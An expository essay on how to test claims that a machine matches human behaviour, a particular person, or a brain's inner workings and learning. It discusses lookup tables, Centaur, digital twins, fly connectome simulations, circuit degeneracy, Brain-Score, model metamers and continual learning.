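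The collection would be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1,000, or about 10^1,431, different strings of 1,000 characters. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still vastly outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A thousand characters is also a very short conversation. Jones and Bergen allowed 300 characters per message, so four full messages would exceed it.

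In terms of states and update rules, the machine's state is the conversation so far, its update rule adds each new line, and its output rule is the table. It can use the judge's name forty minutes after learning it, because the name is part of the state. For an hour of typed conversation, it is behaviourally equivalent to a sensible person. Block still concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers who thought of the replies. If Block is right, intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its answers, so no test of the answers alone can guarantee that a machine is intelligent.

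Block answered the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that he was asking what intelligence is, and that a machine which is possible in principle is enough to show that intelligence involves more than behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), used the size of the table to defend the test. If the table needed for a long enough conversation could not fit into the universe, any real machine that keeps up such a conversation must be using a method that takes less storage than looking up replies. As in Moore's result, a limit on the machine's size makes its behaviour more informative.

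Other philosophers reject Block's conclusion that the machine isn't intelligent. They argue that we credit other people with intelligence without examining their brains, and that it would be odd to change our minds because of what we found inside. Harnad made a similar argument when he imagined learning that some old friends were robots. But his example is persuasive partly because we assume that something inside the friends responds to what we say, whereas we know that Block's machine only looks up its replies in a table. Block's example also doesn't apply to most other machines, unlike Searle's Chinese room, which is an argument against understanding in any program.

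Zhao tries to keep both intuitions, but they are hard to reconcile. Zhao assumes that if a system can learn a mental function's behaviour from observation, then everything necessary for that function leaves a trace in behaviour. This would seem to favour Block's table, yet Zhao's requirement about internal representations rules the table out. New questions can't expose the table, because it has an entry for every question that could be asked within its hour. If it still lacks the function, then the function requires something that doesn't show in behaviour, which contradicts Zhao's assumption. Zhao could reply that in any machine small enough to build, the wrong internal structure would eventually produce wrong answers. That is plausible, but it makes internal structure a reason to expect good behaviour rather than a separate requirement.

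The dispute matters less for the firm's purposes than for a theory of intelligence. The claim about the nurse doesn't require an internal match, so a table that covered a year on the ward would satisfy it. The practical risk comes from partial tables, such as a robot that has memorised the answers to a published nursing exam, though new questions usually expose these. Knowing how a robot works inside also helps predict what it will do beyond the tested range. Block's table, for example, would run out of replies after an hour, when a person could keep talking.

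### Predicting what people choose

Behaviour can also be tested without a conversation or a judge. Psychologists can give people a task, record their choices and measure how well a model predicts them. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called a foundation model of human cognition. *Nature* published the finished study in 2025.

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments on memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decision, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and any reward, and called the collection Psych-101. They then further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, changing only a small set of added parameters.

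To check that Centaur hadn't just memorised its data, the researchers left a tenth of the participants in each experiment out of its training. The model then had to predict these people's choices one at a time, given their earlier choices. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the logarithmic scores in the *Nature* paper. Centaur also predicted choices well in unfamiliar tasks: a version of a known experiment with magic carpets in place of spaceships, a gambling task with an extra option, and tests of logical reasoning, a subject missing from its training data.

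These predictions are impressive, but predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Centaur sees what the participant did before each prediction, so it can recover from its mistakes. A robot would have to continue from its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), let Centaur work through experiments by itself and found that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose tests *Science* reported in July 2025, found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory task where people manage about seven. If the claim of equivalence covers memory, a machine with that recall is far outside the tolerance.

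A second criticism would apply even if Centaur's predictions held up everywhere. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says the case for Centaur rests on the idea that replicating people's behaviour indicates some underlying match with human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects that inference. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them.

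Binz and colleagues partly anticipated this in the *Nature* paper, where they presented Centaur as a model that could help researchers find a theory. For example, they took an experiment in which people chose between products using expert ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, readable model missed. They used these choices to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This shows that Centaur is useful to scientists, but not that it reaches its predictions by the steps people use. They also reported that Centaur's internal activity had become better at predicting human brain scans, which is a different kind of evidence and needs separate examination.

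### Predicting one particular person

Centaur mainly models people in general. A test of a copy of Ruth has to check whether the machine can predict her choices where they differ from everyone else's. The right score isn't entirely obvious, because Ruth doesn't always choose the same way when given the same choice again.

Suppose Ruth answers 200 survey questions and takes the same survey two weeks later. She gives the same answer to 160 of them, or 80 per cent. A model of her matches 136 of her original answers, or 68 per cent. It would be unfair to score the model out of 200 when Ruth doesn't match all of her own answers. Researchers therefore divide the model's 68 per cent by Ruth's 80 per cent, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

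Joon Sung Park and colleagues used this method in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An automated interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used each person's transcript to predict that person's answers to questions. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the model matched about 69 per cent of the subjects' answers. When the subjects retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own answers, which gives the model a normalised accuracy of 0.85. The model did worse in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, with a normalised correlation of 0.66.

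Olivier Toubia and colleagues found much the same in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which put more than 500 questions to about 2,000 people. Their models, of a kind often called digital twins, matched about 72 per cent of people's answers. When people answered the same questions again, they matched about 82 per cent of their own earlier answers, which gives the models a normalised score of 0.88.

A model can get a high score of this kind while capturing little about any particular person. Suppose 85 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right 85 per cent of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.94, yet it makes the same prediction for Ruth as for her neighbour. In Park and colleagues' study, models given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex and politics scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview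 accounted for only 0.14 of the 0.85.

Correlation across people is a stricter test, because a model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, digital twins drew on more than 500 answers from each person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.20 with what those people did, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The twins did only modestly better than a language model with no information about the individual.

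*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates two kinds of correlation for tasks that participants completed twice. One compares people on a single task, such as whether a cautious person's twin is more cautious than other twins. The other compares one person's pattern of responses across many items with their twin's pattern. A twin of Ruth should do well on both. If nearly everyone likes tea more than gambling, correctly predicting that Ruth does too doesn't show that the twin captures how she differs from other people.

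A model can also score above 1 on normalised accuracy without being a faithful copy. Suppose Ruth answers yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Her answers on two separate occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always says yes agrees with her 90 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is about 1.10. It predicts her answers better than her own earlier answers do, but it never says no, as she sometimes does. A faithful copy would score about 1. The firm should therefore aim for a copy that is as consistent as Ruth, and check that its answers vary in the way hers do. The interval between her two attempts matters too, because after a year she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

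Conversation can also test a copy of a particular person, provided the judges know that person. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues built several imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's own by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile ranked some of the imitations above the real replies. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often.

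People make mistakes even when judging someone they know, so their judgements also need a human benchmark. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a machine imitating that person. The best machine, a small language model trained on the person's messages and given a store of memories, passed as the real person in 44 per cent of conversations. The real people passed in 71 per cent. Dividing the machine's rate by the real people's, by analogy with the retest scores, gives about 0.62.

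Wellyanto and colleagues brought back Turing's three-party design and added human impersonators. In one version, friends or colleagues of the paper's lead author talked to him and to a language model that imitated him using about 434,000 messages from his archive, an autobiography and a personality test. They identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another version, they talked to the model and to a friend imitating him, and took the model for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

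The same researchers also ran the game with people only, in groups of three who knew one another well. Interrogators had ten minutes and picked out the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, again no better than chance. They could ask how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, for example, but not personal questions such as what someone had given them for their birthday. Under those rules Ruth's friends could often pass for her, though none of them has a copy of her brain. A useful test of her copy would let her sister ask such personal questions.

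## Testing whether the inner workings match

Ruth's sister could question the copy for months and still not know how it produces its answers. The firm also promised an internal match, down to individual neurons and synapses, so a judge has to examine the copy's inner workings.

Even a judge who cares only about behaviour has a reason to examine a machine's inner workings, because knowing how it works helps to predict what it will do in untested conditions, as with Block's lookup table. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock can show the same time on a wall for years, but only the quartz clock stays accurate on a rolling ship.

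Nobody can yet compare a machine's inner workings with those of a whole human brain, which would cost far more to map than an insect's. The best evidence comes from fruit flies, because researchers have mapped nearly all the connections in a fly's nervous system and can switch particular neurons on or off in living flies.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic movement can reveal very little about the brain behind it. The team started with the connectome of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons and no legs. A connectome doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so the team estimated the missing properties, turned the connectome into a running network and then kept that network fixed.

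They then gave the worm network a simulated fly body. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* describes this body as 67 rigid parts with 102 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Sensory signals from the body went into the worm network, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning. Over many attempts, the training program scored how closely the movements matched those of real flies and adjusted the translator to raise the score, until the body walked realistically.

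Brunton and colleagues regard the result as biologically meaningless. No worm's brain has ever controlled legs, and all the learning took place in the translator. They suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because of reservoir computing. Any network with enough varied activity provides many signals that rise and fall at different times, and a trained translator can add these together in the right proportions to produce almost any rhythm. The walking is therefore weak evidence of where the signals came from.

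*eLife* published the paper with three reviews. The reviewers supported the warning but found gaps in the argument for it. One pointed out that the team had not tried a random network or a shuffled version of the worm's wiring, so the claim that these would work equally well was still a guess. Two others thought walking might be an unusually easy case. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's network may have supplied a biological rhythm that the translator adapted for legs. Getting the network to steer by sight might have been much harder.

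One reviewer also asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly. The judge faces the same problem, because no firm will disclose that its robot has the wrong brain. Another reviewer wondered whether a meaningful model would rely on only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx used many. The number of neurons might be a useful clue, but a direct comparison would be better, changing only the wiring to see whether the behaviour survives.

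### Predicting a fly from its wiring

Two years earlier, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had made this comparison in a model without a body. They simulated about 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain, using a very simple model of each neuron. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls as signals arrive, and drifts back towards rest between them. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each pulse affects the next neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and excites or inhibits it depending on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases.

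All the neurons have the same settings. Shiu and colleagues chose the strength per synapse themselves and took the other settings from earlier research. With these settings, one pulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so neurons usually fire only when many inputs arrive close together. The state x consists mainly of each neuron's voltage and incoming signals, and the update rule f applies the same short rule to every neuron, using the measured wiring. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn.

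The researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthparts. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100.

They then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate or silence the corresponding neurons. The most impressive prediction concerned a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to salt. The model predicted that activating them would discourage feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Both parts of the prediction were correct. This is much better evidence of an internal match than a realistic walk, because nobody had adjusted the model to produce the result.

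Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with the experiments, although many were easy. In one set of experiments, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether the proboscis extended. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not. That is 95 per cent accuracy, but only 14 types caused extension, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87 per cent. Accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 per cent.

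Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibition has nothing to suppress. In a living brain, neurons are often already active, and inhibiting one can allow another to fire. Shiu and colleagues think this difference may be why the model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding. Another cell type for which the model's prediction was wrong seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. The model therefore matches the inner workings of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits at a coarse level, with known gaps.

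### What Eon Systems claimed and what it released

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Futurism reported that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said "a copy of a biological brain" was moving the body, rather than a reinforcement learning policy imitating biology.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a virtual fly built from published parts, mainly Shiu's brain model, a model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. The company's engineers read the activity of only a few in the model and chose by hand how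 strongly each should affect turning, speed or grooming. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then produced the leg movements. The account calls the virtual fly's vision "somewhat 'decorative'", since it has little effect on behaviour, and lists hunger, hormones and learning among the things largely missing.

The brain model therefore influenced whether the fly turned, groomed or ate, but did not produce its realistic leg movements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for its brain model, which was based on the 2024 work, but not the new part, the code that connected the model to the body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that without these details it was unclear whether the model was any more accurate than a random network.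 Shiu agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The Transmitter also reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon Systems describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. The exact method matters less than the fact that part of the system had already learned to walk like a fly and would do so whatever brain was steering it.

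### Flies that play video games

Later in 2026, hobbyists began building on a new map, the connectome of a male fruit fly. It covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists projects in which the connectome appeared to trade Bitcoin and play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

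*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), reports that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator admitted that it was overtrained on one piece of music, didn't work on others and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible network on top of it or adjusted its connections until it could do the task.

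In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), researchers gave a controller the wiring layout of a fly's brain and trained it to move a simulated fly. It learned faster and made smaller errors than the comparison networks. This suggests the layout suits the task, though a controller can learn quickly without working as a fly's brain does.

### Rewiring the fly

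Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, made the comparison missing from the sphinx. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly, using the same model neuron as Shiu and colleagues, and did not train the network or its connection to the body. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and another turned motor neuron activity into leg movements.

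The simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. With the real wiring, they reached 95 per cent of the sources. The researchers then reconnected the neurons at random, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections. The rewired flies reached 18 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for a random walk.

Another of their experiments weakens this evidence that the fly's wiring can navigate. The hand-written rule worked out which way to turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The brain model only supplied a number, from a region called the mushroom body, for how strongly to approach or avoid the smell. When the researchers removed this region, the fly kept walking but reached none of three sources in a smaller arena. When they set the missing number to a constant, roughly its normal value, the fly reached all three. With the same constant, the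 rewired fly reached 2.55 of the three on average. The real wiring was therefore better at producing a suitable number, but it did not have to work out the direction. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

Without using the body, the researchers also tested 15 pathways whose roles were already known from living flies. Seven behaved as expected, then stopped working after the rewiring. In one of the pathways that failed, the neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. Part of that connection is electrical in a real fly, but the connectome records only the chemical part. The pathway worked once the researchers added the missing connection by hand.

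The simulated fly that found nearly every odour had unrealistic internal activity. An odour activated about 68 per cent of the main cells in its mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, and most of these cells were firing even without an odour. The researchers then sent a punishment signal while the fly could smell the odour, and afterwards none of 20 flies went to it. Flies that received the punishment without the odour avoided the odour just as much, so a judge who had seen only the first group would have wrongly thought the model could learn to associate the two. When the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent, the activity became more realistic, and only the flies that had received the odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

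### Different circuits with the same rhythm

If a judge opens the copy of Ruth and finds that many of its synapses are stronger or weaker than hers, the firm might reply that the differences balance out. This is a serious defence because very different circuits can produce the same activity, which neuroscientists call degeneracy.

The classic demonstration concerns a small group of neurons that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron fire in turn, in what is known as the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit with three cells and seven synapses, and gave each of these ten components several possible settings. Six components had five settings and four had six, which gives

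5^6 × 6^4 = 20,250,000

possible circuits. The researchers simulated them all. To decide which ones worked, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range.

These circuits had little in common. Most of the synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested. In one pair with very similar rhythms, every synapse strength and cell property the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. But one synapse was almost always weak in the working circuits, as it is in real lobsters, so the settings still mattered.

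Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits could show how real ones are built. The objection is fair, since a lobster might use only a small part of the range of circuits the model allows. Measurements in living animals have since made the conclusion more plausible. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of these circuits vary by a factor of two to six between animals.

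Degeneracy makes the judge's task harder because healthy animals can produce the same rhythm with very different synapses. A matching rhythm is therefore weak evidence of matching synapses. Because of this variation, a machine meant to match human beings in general does not have to copy any one person's synapses, but if the firm promised a copy of Ruth, the machine has to copy hers.

### Changing the conditions

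Perturbation, or deliberately disturbing a system to see how it responds, can distinguish circuits that look the same in ordinary conditions. Suppose a circuit's speed is the product of two settings. Circuit A has settings of 2 and 6, and circuit B has settings of 3 and 4, so both have a speed of 12. If warming adds 1 to the first setting, A speeds up to 18 and B only to 16. If warming doubles the first setting instead, both reach 24 and the test doesn't distinguish them. Testing for equivalence therefore requires several kinds of disturbance, chosen to affect different parts.

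Crabs have a pyloric rhythm too, and researchers have disturbed it with heat and acid. According to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, crustacean circuits of this kind keep their normal pattern from about 7 to 27 degrees. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes how the crab's rhythm speeds up with warmth while the neurons keep their relative timing, until the pattern breaks down at some higher temperature. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* reports that the rhythm is extremely consistent between animals at moderate temperatures but varies more at extreme ones.

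Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed two of the crab's nerve circuits, one for the stomach and one for the heart, to pH levels from 5.5 to 10.4. The rhythms generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, even though the channels that carry a neuron's electrical currents are sensitive to such changes. Outside that range, some animals' circuits were much more sensitive than others. The researchers think this is probably because the circuits had different underlying properties even when they produced similar rhythms.

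A more precise disturbance can reveal more about the cause. In an example from *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit shifts the timing of the other neurons, and the size of the shift shows how strongly they are connected. Shiu and colleagues similarly silenced neurons one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether feeding stopped in both.

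For these reasons, disturbing a system is a stronger test than watching it run normally. Two systems that respond alike to many different disturbances are more likely to share the same causal organisation, though even a long series of tests leaves more than one possibility. The judge can't heat Ruth's brain until it fails, but doctors know how she responds to an anaesthetic, a sleepless night or a magnetic pulse that briefly disrupts a small area of the brain. If the pulse makes Ruth stumble over her words, an equivalent disturbance in the same part of the copy should make it stumble too.

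Two healthy crabs can fail at different temperatures, so a machine meant to match people in general can fail at any temperature within the human range and still match, but the copy of Ruth should fail at the same temperature she would. A difference that appears only in extreme heat counts against an internal match, even if the firm claims matching behaviour only on ordinary working days.

### Comparing artificial networks with brains

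Most AI systems are not based on a connectome. The artificial units in an image classifier or a language model do not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers can't directly compare the system's wiring diagram with a brain's. They compare patterns of activity instead.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known set of such comparisons. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to an artificial network. Using some of the images, they fit a formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They then score the formula's predictions on the remaining images, correcting for how much the neuron's response varies when the monkey sees the same image again.

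A high score shows that the network contains information that can predict the neuron's activity, but not that the two work in the same way. Suppose a neuron's response is 2a + b, where a measures the edges in an image and b the colour. The network has one unit that responds with a + b and another that responds with a. Adding the two predicts the neuron's response perfectly, although neither unit behaves like the neuron. The fitted formula works much like the trained translator in the sphinx, and the more flexible it is, the less a good result shows about the network.

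A network can also predict brain activity for the wrong reason. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that because different features tend to occur together in natural images, a network that recognises objects by texture may predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. They recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time.

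*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler flaw in some tests of language models. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to resemble one another. If researchers pick test items at random from a recording, many will have been recorded close in time to items used to fit the formula. In such tests, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Centaur's success at predicting brain scans therefore also needs cautious interpretation.

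Even with a sound similarity score, researchers must decide how high a score is high enough. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model must match behaviour and that its internal activity must be as similar to a brain's as one brain's is to another's on the same measure. This threshold is sensible for a machine meant to match a species, because the machine doesn't have to resemble a brain more closely than other brains do.

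The main weakness is that the standard depends on the measure and on the quality of the recordings. Suppose one monkey's recorded neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.6, while a model reaches 0.5 and fails. If the researchers had recorded fewer neurons in the first monkey, the correlation between the monkeys might have been 0.45, and the same model would have passed. Degeneracy is also a problem, because similar activity in ordinary conditions can have different causes. The test would be more convincing if researchers repeated it under perturbation.

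Another approach is to find different inputs that a network processes as if they were the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded the activity that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The result, called a model metamer, is equivalent to the original for the rest of the network. If human perception ignores the same differences, people should recognise the metamer as the same thing as the original.

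Metamers are artificial images or sounds generated to produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural image or sound does. Metamers from the later stages of many networks looked or sounded like noise to people, and other networks frequently failed to recognise them too. Training the networks to resist small, misleading changes to their inputs made their metamers easier to recognise. People's ability to recognise the metamers did not simply follow the networks' scores on standard brain comparisons, so testing with metamers detects differences that those scores miss.

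Nobody meets such images in daily life, so the robot nurse can fail this test and still satisfy the firm's claim. The test can find two images that look the same to the network but different to a person, but it can't find the reverse. For the copy of Ruth, though, one clear failure would be enough to show a mismatch. If the copy sees her sister's face in a picture that looks like static to Ruth, the two process images differently, however well the copy recognises the sister at the door.

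## Testing whether learning and self-modification match

Suppose the copy of Ruth passes every test on the day the firm switches it on. A week later, she and the copy both start learning Finnish. If the copy learns faster or forgets sooner than she does, the two will soon behave differently, and the first day's tests may not have revealed that difference. A claim that a system is equivalent to a brain that learns has to cover the update rule (how experience changes the system) as well as the present state. Two systems have learning equivalence if the same experience changes their later behaviour in the same way.

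Consider two simple learners that pull a lever and estimate the probability p of a reward. Both start at 0.5. After each reward, a learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction a, the learning rate, of the remaining distance to 1:

new p = p + a(1 − p)

After n rewards in a row, the estimate is therefore

p = 1 − 0.5(1 − a)^n

| Rewards so far | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
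| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A judge testing the learners would find no difference between them before the first reward and almost none after the fortieth. To see how they differ, the judge has to test them while they are learning.

The judge also has to vary the experience. Suppose the learner with a rate of 0.2 moves its estimate towards 0 by the same fraction whenever a reward fails to appear. After five rewards followed by five failures, its estimate is 0.27, but if the failures come first, it is 0.73. A third learner calculates its estimate by adding 1 to the number of rewards and dividing by the number of pulls plus 2. Its estimate also starts at 0.5, but ends there in either order. This is because the third learner weights all events equally, while the learner with a rate of 0.2 gives more weight to recent ones.

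To test the copy, the judge could teach it and Ruth the same unfamiliar material, record their mistakes as they learn, and test them again after a day and after a month. The tests should include new examples, to see whether both apply what they have learned in the same way, and old skills, to see whether the new learning has damaged those skills. The judge also needs a control condition, like the punishment without an odour in the simulated-fly experiment.

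### How a brain changes itself

A brain learns on several timescales. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them often strengthens within minutes and can stay stronger for hours or much longer. Over days, neurons grow and lose the small spines that carry many of their synapses. Young children have considerably more synapses than adults in parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The brain removes many of these synapses during childhood and adolescence, and experience influences which ones remain.

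Experience changes a brain more strongly at some ages than at others. In the 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. After they reopened it, few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, whereas the same treatment had little effect on adult cats. Researchers use the term "sensitive period" for a time when experience has an unusually strong effect. Language learning shows a milder age effect, since people who start a new language late rarely sound like native speakers. A robot that learned Finnish as easily at seventy as at four would be better at it than people are, so it would lack learning equivalence over a lifetime.

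Sleep matters too. In sleeping rats, cells in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of events, repeat sequences of activity from the day. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps memories last. A copy of Ruth that never slept would need another process with the same effect, or its memories would fade at a different rate from hers.

Brains can also reorganise after damage. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2018) describes frogs that at first cannot open their mouths to catch prey after damage to a nerve involved in feeding, but learn to do it again. Corbacho uses a simulated frog to explain the recovery. In Corbacho's theory, the brain builds internal models that predict the results of the animal's actions, and it can build new ones when the old ones stop working.

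The brain can change itself only within limits. People who have been blind from birth can use parts of the visual cortex to read Braille, but no adult brain can double its number of neurons or grow a second hippocampus. The skull limits the brain's volume, and the blood supply limits its energy. Neurons that become too active or too quiet tend to adjust their sensitivity until their activity returns to normal. These limits are part of the brain's update rule, so a machine that matches the rule has to share them, at least over the period and under the conditions that the equivalence claim covers.

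### Machines that keep learning

Most language models do their main learning before anyone uses them. A training program adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one artificial unit affects another, and the developer then keeps the weights fixed. Afterwards the model can still use information from the current conversation, and the software around it can save notes as text and add them to the model's input later. A robot built this way counts as a learning robot because its notes are part of its state x and change what it does next.

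Such a robot learns like a nurse who can no longer form lasting memories and relies on a diary. The diary works well for recording a patient's allergy but less well for teaching the hand movements needed to find a vein. Written notes also don't fade or blur as memories do. If equivalence is claimed only for learning facts about patients over a year, these differences might stay within the tolerance. A claim about practical skills probably needs a machine whose weights can change.

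Continual learning means updating a network's weights throughout its life, and it has two well-known problems. New training can overwrite what the network learned before (catastrophic forgetting), and the network can become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). Methods that protect old knowledge may make new learning harder, so a designer has to balance the two.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the second problem in language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights outside their vocabulary tables. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of each language, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of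 the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the original model never learned Vietnamese.

Training on other languages at first helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh, when it had trained on about 280 billion tokens. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The researchers concluded that size alone probably won't prevent the problem. They also found a loss of plasticity when they mixed the languages together, so abrupt changes of language can't fully explain it.

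These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the measured changes were modest. The largest model improved by a little over 1.5 per cent before it declined. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how soon a much larger model would start to decline. But it shows that the ability to learn needs its own test, since a model can keep doing well in familiar languages while it becomes slower at learning a new one.

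Loss of plasticity doesn't automatically count against equivalence, because people become worse at learning languages too. The test is whether the machine's decline follows the human course. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that loss of plasticity was accompanied by larger weights and inactive units, among other changes, but they could not identify a cause, so we can't assume that it resembles the end of a sensitive period in a child. They still describe continual learning as a frontier for language models, so a firm that said its robot had been learning like a person for twenty years would be claiming an advance beyond that frontier.

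### Matching the child instead of the adult

A firm could build a machine that learns as a child does and teach it, instead of copying everything an adult has learned. Turing (1950) proposed such a "child machine" in the same paper as his test. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change its design and try again, much as evolution does but with more foresight.

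The firm would match the brain's update rule and its state at birth, then rely on experience to produce the adult state. Eliashberg argues in *Concept of E-machine* that this is the only practical target. He calls the untrained brain B(0) and the brain after t years of learning B(t). He thinks a description of B(0) could fit on a floppy disk, because the genome encodes it, whereas a description of B(t) after ten years might need terabytes, because the brain gets most of its complexity from experience.

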